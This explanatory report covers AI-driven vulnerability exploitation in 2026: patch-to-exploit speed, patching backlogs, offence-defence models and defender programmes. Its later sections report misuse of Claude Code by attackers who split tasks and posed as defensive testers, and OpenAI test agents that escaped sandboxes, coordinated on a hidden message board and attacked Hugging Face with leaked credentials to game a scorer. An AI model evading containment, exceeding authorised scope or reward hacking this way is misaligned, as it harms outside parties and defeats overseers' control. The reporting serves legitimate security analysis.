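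Mythos Preview produced its first crash in about 12 minutes and crashes for 14 of the 18 flaws within roughly three hours. It wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 managed two exploits, and two other models managed one each.

Mozilla puts fixes for its Firefox browser into a public code repository before it ships them, and for these flaws the median wait until release was 19 days. An attacker who had started as soon as the first fix became public would have had an exploit 18 days before any user could install the repaired version. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who update slowly. That secrecy protects them less if attackers can build an exploit from the fix alone.

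On Windows, where the models had no source code, Mythos Preview was the only model in the test to build any exploits. It built eight from 21 patches, and each gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The average cost was about $2,000 per exploit.

The experiment's Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript component on its own, not the whole browser, and an attacker must still find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But within months of Anthropic's demonstration, a model that anyone can download was doing similar work. In October, *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reported that this model, GLM-5.3, had turned unreleased Firefox fixes into one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

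Attackers may sometimes not need the patch. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes an open-source developer who knew only roughly what a security flaw was about, but whose AI agents found a way to exploit it before the public fix was available. Open-source projects rely on embargoes, in which the few people who know about a flaw keep quiet until the fix is ready. If a rumour is enough for an agent to find the flaw, embargoes will protect much less than they used to.

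### How quickly attackers strike in practice

Security companies measure how fast attackers move in practice by counting the days between the publication of a flaw and its first known use in an attack. Their results differ widely. Rapid7's average for July to September 2026 was three days. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) finds that attackers usually strike within a week. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that an average kept by Google's threat analysts has dropped below zero, which means that attackers typically strike before a fix is out. But Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, calculated a median of 272 days.

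| Data | Flaws counted | Time from publication to exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Help Net Security) | Exploited flaws, by year | Average of 63 days in 2018, since then below zero |
| CrowdSec | 332 exploited flaws, late 2024 to mid-2026 | 36% within a day, 63% within a week |
| Rapid7 (Pogorelec) | 43 serious flaws newly exploited in July to September 2026 | Average of 3 days, 71% within a week |
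| Heaton | 1,656 flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities | Median of 272 days, 23% within a week |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the catalogue dates flaws. According to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, catalogues date a flaw by when they first listed it, not by when attacks began. CISA started its catalogue only in November 2021, so a flaw that attackers had been using since 2017 appears in it with a delay of at least four years. The median of 272 days therefore probably greatly overstates how long attackers take.

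Heaton is still right that old flaws matter. In the first week of September 2026, sensors tracked by Zero Day Clock recorded attempts to use flaws published in 2017 and 2018. The systems are vulnerable because nobody repaired them, and a model that writes exploits faster doesn't change that, since exploits for these flaws have existed for years.

Google's average exploit time poses a different problem for the premise, because it had already fallen from 63 days to below zero in data that ended in 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. The models of 2026 therefore can't be why attackers were already quick to exploit the flaws they cared about most. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 goes further, saying that people confuse AI's effect on finding flaws with a surge in exploitation that "hasn't materialized".

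Google's analysts see more of an effect. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that they counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. They attribute the rise to attackers quickly weaponising dangerous flaws rather than to a large increase in new zero-days, and they think attackers may be using AI to analyse patches.

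AI probably adds more to the breadth of attacks than to their speed. There have always been more published flaws than experts with time to exploit them, so experts never got to most of them. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls this attacker scarcity. Irregular argues that a software company with 50 employees faces little risk of an expert intrusion because experts have more valuable targets, not because the company has good defences. At $1,000 or $2,000 per exploit, attackers can afford to exploit many more flaws and target much smaller victims.

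### How long repairs take

Moody's found that half of the flaws known to be under attack remained unpatched 87 days after disclosure. For flaws with no known attacks, the median time to patch was 107 days. The data are from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years, so they predate that spring's AI models.

Installing an update on a laptop takes minutes, but on a server that other systems depend on, someone first has to find out whether the server runs the affected software. They then test the fix on a copy, agree on a restart time with the server's users, and prepare a way to undo the update in case something breaks. Even automatic services roll out updates in stages. Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft's Autopatch takes about seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organisation's machines, and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

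Known attacks are about the strongest reason an organisation can have to hurry, yet they shorten the median repair time by only 20 days, from 107 to 87. The two groups of flaws may differ in other ways, such as how hard they are to fix, but the comparison suggests that organisations don't repair flaws much faster when the danger is greater.

AI also speeds up repairs. Mozilla writes that better models, and better techniques for steering them, transformed its search for bugs within a few months. It now ships small Firefox updates about once a week instead of once a month. Meserole expects AI agents to write patches, test them and speed up their deployment. But most of these gains go to the company that makes the software. A hospital's records system, unlike Firefox, usually doesn't install its own updates in the background.

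Finding flaws faster can even slow repair for everyone who has to install the fixes. According to Greig, the number of disclosed vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. If the fixes a team receives each month double from 80 to 160, and it can install only 100, its backlog grows by 60 a month and reaches 360 after half a year. A new fix that waits its turn will then take more than three and a half months to install, although the team works as fast as before.

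Defenders can install the most urgent fixes first, but it has become harder to tell which those are. Rapid7 counted only 43 serious flaws that attackers newly exploited in one quarter, so a team that could pick those out would have few fixes to rush. In the Windows experiment, Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and used one of the "unlikely" ones to take full control of the machine. The ratings reflect what human researchers would find worth the effort, so teams that rely on them may now leave the wrong flaws until last.

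Defenders can also add capacity to repair vulnerabilities. In October 2026, a run of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities, known as Black October, strained incident response teams. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees the strain as a sign that the system is working, because it came from more people and money going into repair. He also expects the rise in disclosed vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

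### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which a working exploit exists and the affected systems remain unfixed. If both times start on the day the fix becomes public, then

exposure window = repair time − exploit time

and the window is zero if the repair comes first. Suppose an organisation needs 30 days to repair its systems. If attackers need 20 days to write an exploit, it is exposed for 10 days. If they need one day, it is exposed for 29. The organisation has done nothing differently, and its exposure has almost tripled.

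The same change affects slower and faster organisations differently. One that takes 87 days to patch, the Moody's median, goes from 67 days of exposure to 86, an increase of 28%. One that takes 14 days used to be safe and is now exposed for 13. In relative terms, faster exploits do the most harm to organisations whose patching used to be fast enough. Xiao and colleagues likewise write that even systems on a "responsible" schedule are now far easier targets.

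The harm from faster exploitation also has a limit. Cutting the exploit time from 20 days to one adds 19 days of exposure, but cutting it from one day to one hour adds less than a day. For flaws that a model can already exploit within hours of the patch, further gains in speed add little exposure. Exposure can last longer than the repair time only if attackers start before the fix exists, as they do with zero-days. If they have an exploit seven days before the fix comes out, the organisation with a 30-day repair time is exposed for 37 days.

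A longer window makes an attack more likely, though not certain. If an exposed system has a 1% chance of being hit each day, the chance of at least one hit is about 10% over 10 days and 25% over 29. If cheap exploits also double the number of attackers, so that the daily chance is 2%, the 29-day chance rises to 44%. These daily rates are invented, but they show why a longer window and more attackers are worse together than either is alone.

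### Lead time and warning

Some preparations take much longer than installing a patch, such as replacing old software, dividing a network so that one stolen password doesn't give access to all of it, or hiring staff. Defenders need to finish this work within the lead time, which is the time between the first model gaining an ability and attackers getting access to that ability.

Lead time by itself depends on the lag between closed models and attackers, and not on how fast the frontier is moving. Speed comes in because defenders can start before the dangerous model exists, if weaker models alert them. Suppose they start once models are k doublings short of a dangerous level of ability. If ability doubles every D months and attackers lag by L months, the total warning is

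W = k × D + L

If k = 2 and the lag is six months, defenders have 22 months when the doubling time is eight months and 14 months when it is four. A repair programme that takes 18 months would finish four months early in the first case and four months late in the second. If a single model makes both doublings at once, defenders have only the six-month lag, and the programme finishes a year late. AISI's estimates of the doubling time fell from eight months to 4.7 within a few months, so defenders might reasonably have planned for the slower pace.

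Meserole's testimony contains the best reply to this argument. If the gains of 2026 followed a trend that had been visible for two years, defenders could have extrapolated it and started preparing in 2024, without waiting for a warning from a model two doublings short of the 2026 level. On this view, the problem was inattention, and fast progress alone doesn't shorten the time available to defenders who plan ahead.

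That would be right if organisations acted on forecasts. Meserole himself says policymakers knew little about the trend, and calls their surprise a wake-up call. The Moody's figures are more discouraging, because organisations that are so slow to fix flaws already under attack seem unlikely to spend money preparing for attacks that are only forecast. A hospital or a water company also can't learn from a general trend which of its systems will become vulnerable, or when.

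A sudden gain might even help, because people notice it. After Mythos Preview, five governments issued a joint warning, and selected defenders in a programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A slower rise to the same level might have prompted neither, and organisations given three years of warning instead of three months can still waste it. Nobody can test whether the same gain does more damage when it happens faster, so the fourth premise rests more on arithmetic and judgement than the others do. It is most convincing for work that people can't rush even when they are paying attention.

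### Industrial equipment

Xiao and colleagues say N-days have done the most harm in industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances. This equipment often has fixed maintenance periods, software that only the manufacturer can change, or a contract that forbids downtime. For example, the controller for a town's water pumps can't restart whenever an update arrives.

Suppose a plant installs updates once a year, during a planned shutdown. A fix that comes out at a random moment waits six months on average. If the time attackers need to exploit the flaw falls from 20 days to one, the plant's average exposure grows from about 163 days to about 182, or by 11%. The increase is small because the plant was already exposed for more than five months on average.

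Such plants were safe mostly because few attackers had the skills or a reason to attack them. Meserole warns that small operators in water, energy and healthcare may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort in the past, and that automation is likely to change this. How long these operators have to prepare depends on when ordinary attackers get a model that can attack industrial equipment. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system in May 2026. If open-weight models can do the same within the usual four to seven months, a plant that shuts down once a year may have at most one shutdown in which to prepare.

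Owners have quicker options than patching. They can disconnect equipment from the internet, or put a separate, well-maintained machine in front of it to check all incoming traffic. These measures leave the flaw in place, but owners can take them without waiting for the next shutdown. The estimate of about six months' exposure is therefore too pessimistic for plants whose owners know which equipment is connected, though it is about right for other plants.

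### The move to new cryptography

Encryption is even slower to replace. Most secure connections today depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful time but a large quantum computer could. The US standards agency NIST has published replacement standards, including ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Large organisations need years to switch because they have to change software, hardware and certificates in nearly everything that communicates, and both ends of a connection have to support the new method before either can drop the old one.

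In late November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice problems that one of its internal models had found. The most important was a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems much faster than experts had thought possible. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concludes that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve but still recommends going ahead with the move to these two schemes. NIST also stood by its standards in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026).

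A separate warning about the older systems came in the same week. Martin describes a public notice that AI companies had disclosed discoveries, whose details are secret, affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The Record, the news site Martin writes for, reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency considers these discoveries unrelated to the lattice results. US officials urged organisations to switch faster, though they saw no immediate and widespread threat.

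So organisations have to replace the old systems quickly while researchers are still working out how much the lattice results matter for the new ones. With encryption, an attacker can also record messages now and read them once there is a way to break them. A repair protects only what people send afterwards, so a medical record that must stay private for 30 years may already be exposed if someone has copied it.

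On the other hand, defenders got close to the best warning they could hope for. The companies told governments before publishing anything about the systems in use, the replacement standards still stand, and many organisations had already begun switching to them because of quantum computers. Martin also reports that the US National Security Agency pressed AI companies to curb research on breaking encryption, and that Anthropic then said it would block all customers from using Claude for such work.

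How much time this secrecy gives defenders depends on how soon someone else makes the same discoveries. If one model found them, someone else's comparable model could probably find them too, and restrictions on Claude do not apply to a model that people can download. The open-weight lag is a poor guide to the exact date, because it is measured from a model's release, and companies may use their strongest models internally for some time before that. But even a lead of one or two years would be too short for a change that takes large organisations longer to complete.

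## Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and they have two advantages. A software company has its own source code, which is easier to search for flaws than the finished program. It can also release a single update that removes a flaw from every machine that installs it. If AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, defenders could gain more than attackers.

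People who find the recent gains alarming often accept that defenders will gain as much as attackers in the long run. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the programme that gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic predicts that such models will eventually make software far more secure. But it expects new risks while AI finds flaws faster than people patch them. People disagree mostly about how bad that period will be and whether it will end.

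### The long-run case for defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides in a conflict invest more. Their models of several kinds of conflict tend to show that extra investment favours attackers while total investment is low and defenders once it is high enough.

A simple calculation shows how this could work for software. Suppose a program has N flaws. Attackers find each one with probability a, and defenders find and fix each one in time with probability d. If the two searches are independent, the number of flaws that attackers can use is on average

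N × a × (1 − d)

If both sides have the same model, each finds any given flaw with probability p. If defenders also fix everything they find, the number of flaws attackers can use becomes N × p × (1 − p). For a program with 100 flaws, that is 9 usable flaws when p is 10%, 25 when p is 50%, 9 when p is 90%, and about 1 when p is 99%. Better models make the program less safe until each side finds half the flaws, and safer after that.

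This only works if the supply of flaws can run low. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, studied seven and a half years of changes to OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. Of the vulnerabilities reported in that time, 62% had been in the code from the start of the study. People reported these old vulnerabilities less often as time passed, as one would expect if the old code was slowly running out of flaws that people could find. But Mythos Preview's discovery of the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw shows that a better searcher can find more flaws in code that had seemed well searched.

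Defenders can also remove many flaws at once. Meserole suggests using AI agents to rewrite old software in memory-safe languages, which stop a program from reading or writing outside its own memory, the type of error behind the FFmpeg flaw. In August 2026 Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, and TNW (2026) reports that part of the money will go to designs that prevent whole classes of attack.

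AI also helps defenders catch intruders. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* reports that after a break-in, the AI company Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. That speed could help defenders stop an attack still under way.

### What has to be true for defence to win

The calculation assumed that defenders fix every flaw they find. If they fix only a share f of them in time, attackers are left with N × p × (1 − f × p) usable flaws. For 100 flaws, the results are:

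| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | All found flaws fixed | 90% fixed | Half fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 17.1 | 49.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 50 |

The number of usable flaws peaks when p, the share of flaws each side can find, equals 1/(2f), where f is the share of discovered flaws that defenders fix. If defenders fix half or less of what they find, the number keeps rising as models improve, so every improvement helps attackers more than defenders. Even if defenders fix 90%, models that find every flaw leave the program about as exposed as it was when each side could find only a tenth of them. The long-run case for defence therefore depends heavily on how many of the discovered flaws defenders fix.

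A head start in finding flaws also helps defenders, but it helps little if they fix few of the flaws they find. Say there are 100 flaws and attackers find half of them. If defenders fix 90% of what they find, raising the share they find from half to 90% lowers the number of usable flaws from 27.5 to 9.5. If they fix only 10%, the same head start lowers it from 47.5 to 45.5.

The assumption that the two searches are independent is probably wrong. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated that someone else independently finds 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year. In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart estimated about 6% a year for a private collection of zero-days. With so little overlap, a defender who fixes a flaw usually fixes one that no attacker had. When many people run similar models on the same code, they presumably find more of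 the same flaws. That overlap makes each fix more valuable, but it also makes leaving a discovered flaw unfixed more dangerous.

Irregular argues that attackers gain more overall, because they can pick the weakest point while defenders must protect every point. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, thinks such general claims are misguided. She defines the balance for a particular attacker and defender, as what each gains from an operation minus what it costs them. She argues that these costs depend mostly on how well an organisation manages complicated technology. On her account, attackers have succeeded mainly because defenders manage their systems badly and because attackers usually have simpler goals. Her main case is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, which very likely cost the attackers much more than the defenders.

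If Slayton is right, the same AI model could help defenders more at a browser company and attackers more at a rural hospital. Some equipment can't be repaired, for example because its manufacturer no longer exists. If 5% of the machines in a network of 200 are like this, better flaw-finding helps only attackers on those ten machines, unless the owner isolates or replaces them.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

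Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, mostly organisations that build or maintain critical software, and Anthropic announced in June that it would add about 150 more. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic took this figure from a survey that only some partners answered, and it thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

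The best figures on repair are for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. The model first produces candidates, which Anthropic defines as every distinct crash or suspected flaw. Six outside security firms try to reproduce a selection of these, judge how serious they are, and write reports for the people who maintain the software. Anthropic also sends some findings to the maintainers without this check. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, recorded the early totals in June, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November on its public dashboard.

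| Stage | Total reported in June 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 | 14,947 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3,491 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 532 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%. But Anthropic reported flaws more than six times as fast as maintainers patched them, so the number waiting for a patch grew from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Some of those reports were only weeks old, and maintainers normally have 90 days before the finder publishes the details. Anthropic also notes that the dashboard counts patches that maintainers have released, which many users may not have installed.

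The head start therefore helped defenders less than it first appeared to. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 421 patches on the dashboard in early September, compared with 26,153 candidate vulnerabilities. Open-weight models with skills like those of Mythos Preview appeared at about the same time. Many of the remaining candidates may be false alarms or trivial bugs, but outside firms hadn't yet checked most of them, so nobody knew how many.

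Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck is the programme's most persistent critic. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. That count is probably too low, because he has traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and maintainers generally publish a flaw once they have a fix for it. He also takes the ledger's 1,670 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so most of them do not support his point. The 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence for it.

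His point about quality is better supported. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports and reviewed 34. He decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and that six were real but minor.

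Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the findings its outside firms reviewed were real. The two results conflict less sharply than they seem to. The firms count a bug as real even if the maintainer would never fix it, for example because attackers can't reach that part of the code, and curl is a single, unusually well-examined project. But someone still has to read each report, and when the firms don't, maintainers like Stenberg have to. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

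In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. The ledger partly addresses the second complaint because it contains a digital fingerprint of each finding, which lets outsiders check later that Anthropic hasn't altered the details.

Repair seems to go much better when whoever finds a vulnerability owns the code. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, and fixed them. Companies using Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's own code and suggests repairs, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was available to anyone, so early access to the strongest model isn't always the most important factor.

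OpenAI's equivalent programme is called Daybreak. Its scanning tool, Codex Security, covered more than 30,000 codebases between March and June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). People marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and software judged over 500,000 more to be fixed. OpenAI doesn't say how many findings there were in total, so the share that remains open is unknown. The automatic count is weaker evidence than the manual one, because a code change can make a finding disappear without repairing a real flaw.

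For open-source projects, OpenAI started a scheme called Patch the Planet, in which paid security researchers check the findings, remove duplicates and prepare patches before a maintainer sees anything. The first five-day sprint produced hundreds of issues to review and dozens of accepted patches. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that, in 94% of the widely used projects examined, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of a year's new code. Reports can easily arrive much faster than a team that small can handle them.

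AI can write patches as well as find flaws. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced patches for 11, CSIS reports. But a bad patch can create a new flaw. The Hacker News cites the security firm Veracode, which found that about 44% of AI coding tasks introduced a security risk. That figure covers AI-written code in general, not patches specifically, but it is a good reason for people to keep reviewing AI patches, which takes time.

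By October, Anthropic had concluded that finding flaws was no longer the difficult part. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), it wrote that it was limited by its own capacity to check findings. That month, when it announced a broader effort to support defenders, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### The cost of patching in a hurry

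Defenders can respond by installing patches faster, but this also carries risks. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported a week of failures at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's failure to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The agency's failure is the clearest case so far of defensive work causing damage, though it is only one case.

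In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Because updates can cause such failures, careful administrators wait a little and let others discover the problems first. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) weighed the risk of a bad patch against the risk of an attack and found that the best times to install were about 10 and 30 days after release.

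Faster exploits make it riskier to delay installing a patch. Suppose a new patch has a 2% chance of breaking a machine, and waiting ten days lowers this to 1% because the maker withdraws some bad patches. If the chance of an attack is 0.05% a day, waiting adds about 0.5 percentage points to the risk of a break-in, so an administrator who thinks a break-in and a breakdown are equally bad should wait. If the chance of an attack rises to 0.2% a day, waiting adds about 2 points, and the administrator should install at once. Even if the administrator makes the best choice in each case, the combined risk of a break-in or breakdown rises from about 1.5% to 2%.

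Automated testing and an easy way to undo an update reduce the harm that hurried patching can cause. Large technology companies generally have both, but the organisations that patch slowest often have neither. Hurrying those organisations may therefore do the most harm.

### Attacks that used AI

Anthropic's November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes the first large espionage campaign in which an AI model did most of the work. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

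The attackers split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Claude then mapped the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploit code, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its likely value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six decision points in each campaign. Claude also sometimes made things up, reporting login details that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret it had uncovered.

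The account comes from Anthropic, whose model the attackers used, and some security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical evidence for others to check it. If the account is accurate, AI could already save skilled attackers a great deal of labour in 2025. The attackers relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools, so the account is not evidence that AI had given them techniques they lacked.

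Meserole testified that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced agents at every stage of an attack, and that fairly unskilled criminals were using AI to write ransomware and then selling it.

CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that on 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel.

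According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. AI is suspected, but not confirmed, to be involved in many of the breaches. A single flaw in a popular product can also lead to hundreds of reports at once, so part of the rise may be temporary.

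On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Targeting doesn't necessarily mean damage, but three agencies in three countries noticed a change within about the same three months, and AI probably had something to do with it.

### Whether better hacking means more harm

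Sceptics draw a different lesson from the same reports. The National Cyber Security Centre also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. If installing updates, requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping proper records stops an attack, it hardly matters whether a person or a model carried it out. On this view, the models' strong results on AISI's cyber ranges have little to do with the attacks organisations face.

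Garrity's figures seem to support this. Of the 442 published vulnerabilities that he traces to Anthropic, attackers have exploited two. But Anthropic reports these flaws privately and gives maintainers time to repair them before publishing them, which could also explain the low number. And attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws in any year, whoever finds them. To settle the question, one would need to know how many flaws attackers have found with AI and kept secret, and Garrity's data don't cover those.

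A better sceptical argument is that a lack of exploits was never the main thing holding criminals back. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that attackers got in through a software vulnerability in 20% of breaches and with stolen login details in 22%. A gang that can buy a password doesn't need a zero-day, but it still has to work out which files are valuable, frighten the victim into paying, and turn the payment into money it can spend.

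Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that most internet users come to no harm, despite their poor defences, because an attack on millions of people has to pay off on average. Some people use their dog's name as a password, for example, but finding out the names of a million dogs would cost more than the accounts are worth.

This explains past restraint well, but it is worrying now because AI agents lower that cost. Suppose researching one person takes $20 of a criminal's time, the attack works on one person in a hundred, and each success brings in $500. The average return is $5 a person, so the criminal doesn't bother. If an agent does the research for $1, the same attack makes a profit of $4 a person, even though it uses no new methods and basic security would still stop it. An agent can also help with other steps that sceptics mention, such as sorting stolen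 files, as Claude did in the 2025 campaign. It probably helps least with moving the money.

The advice to improve basic security is sound, and for most organisations it is more useful than access to a frontier model. But security agencies have given it for years, and the Moody's figures suggest that many organisations are slow to fix even flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Calling an attack "preventable" means that a well-run organisation could have stopped it, but the attackers in these reports can choose targets that are less well run.

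Ordinary attackers have also had little time with the better models. Open-weight models comparable to Mythos Preview have been available only since about September, which is roughly when the British and Japanese figures start to rise. The timing is consistent with harm increasing as capable models spread, but the critical flaws disclosed in the same weeks, during Black October, would have led to more attacks anyway.

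## When the model itself takes the harmful action

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking a hacking test at OpenAI and, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face to try to get a better score.

Unauthorised actions like this leave defenders less time than misuse does, because developers expose their own networks, and everything an agent can reach from them, as soon as they run the model.

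### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent must use a specified software vulnerability to retrieve a hidden text called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which were supposed to keep them away from the internet and from each other. It had switched off the safeguards that stop customers from using the models for hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

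According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the trouble began two months earlier, during training rather than a hacking test. On 8 May, an agent was working on a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to break into an internal service to reach the internet, but failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the same service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began to answer them, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet.

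OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. One of its teams noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI repaired it, withdrew the agents' credentials and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found a new way out and set up a new message board.

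On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of the systems that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They also took passwords and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later.

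Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they gained full control of a group of research machines. An OpenAI alert on 19 July led to an investigation, 11 days after the agents had regained internet access. OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the incident did not affect its customers' data. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, played a smaller part.

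### What the agents wanted

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on AI agents to do much of the reading. They warn that these AI readers made errors.

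Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among 198 that none of its models had solved.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flags without exploiting anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer and hoped Hugging Face's systems would hold clues to how it worked. OpenAI at first thought the agents were after the answers. METR examined 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that about 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records.

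OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents were guarding against. They could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack gained them nothing.

Researchers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced it.

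The agents usually knew that Hugging Face was outside the limits of the test, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some refused to take part, and one continued the attack but decided against shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines. Still, of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90% joined in.

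### The pause in training

OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on the newest models the company intended to release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

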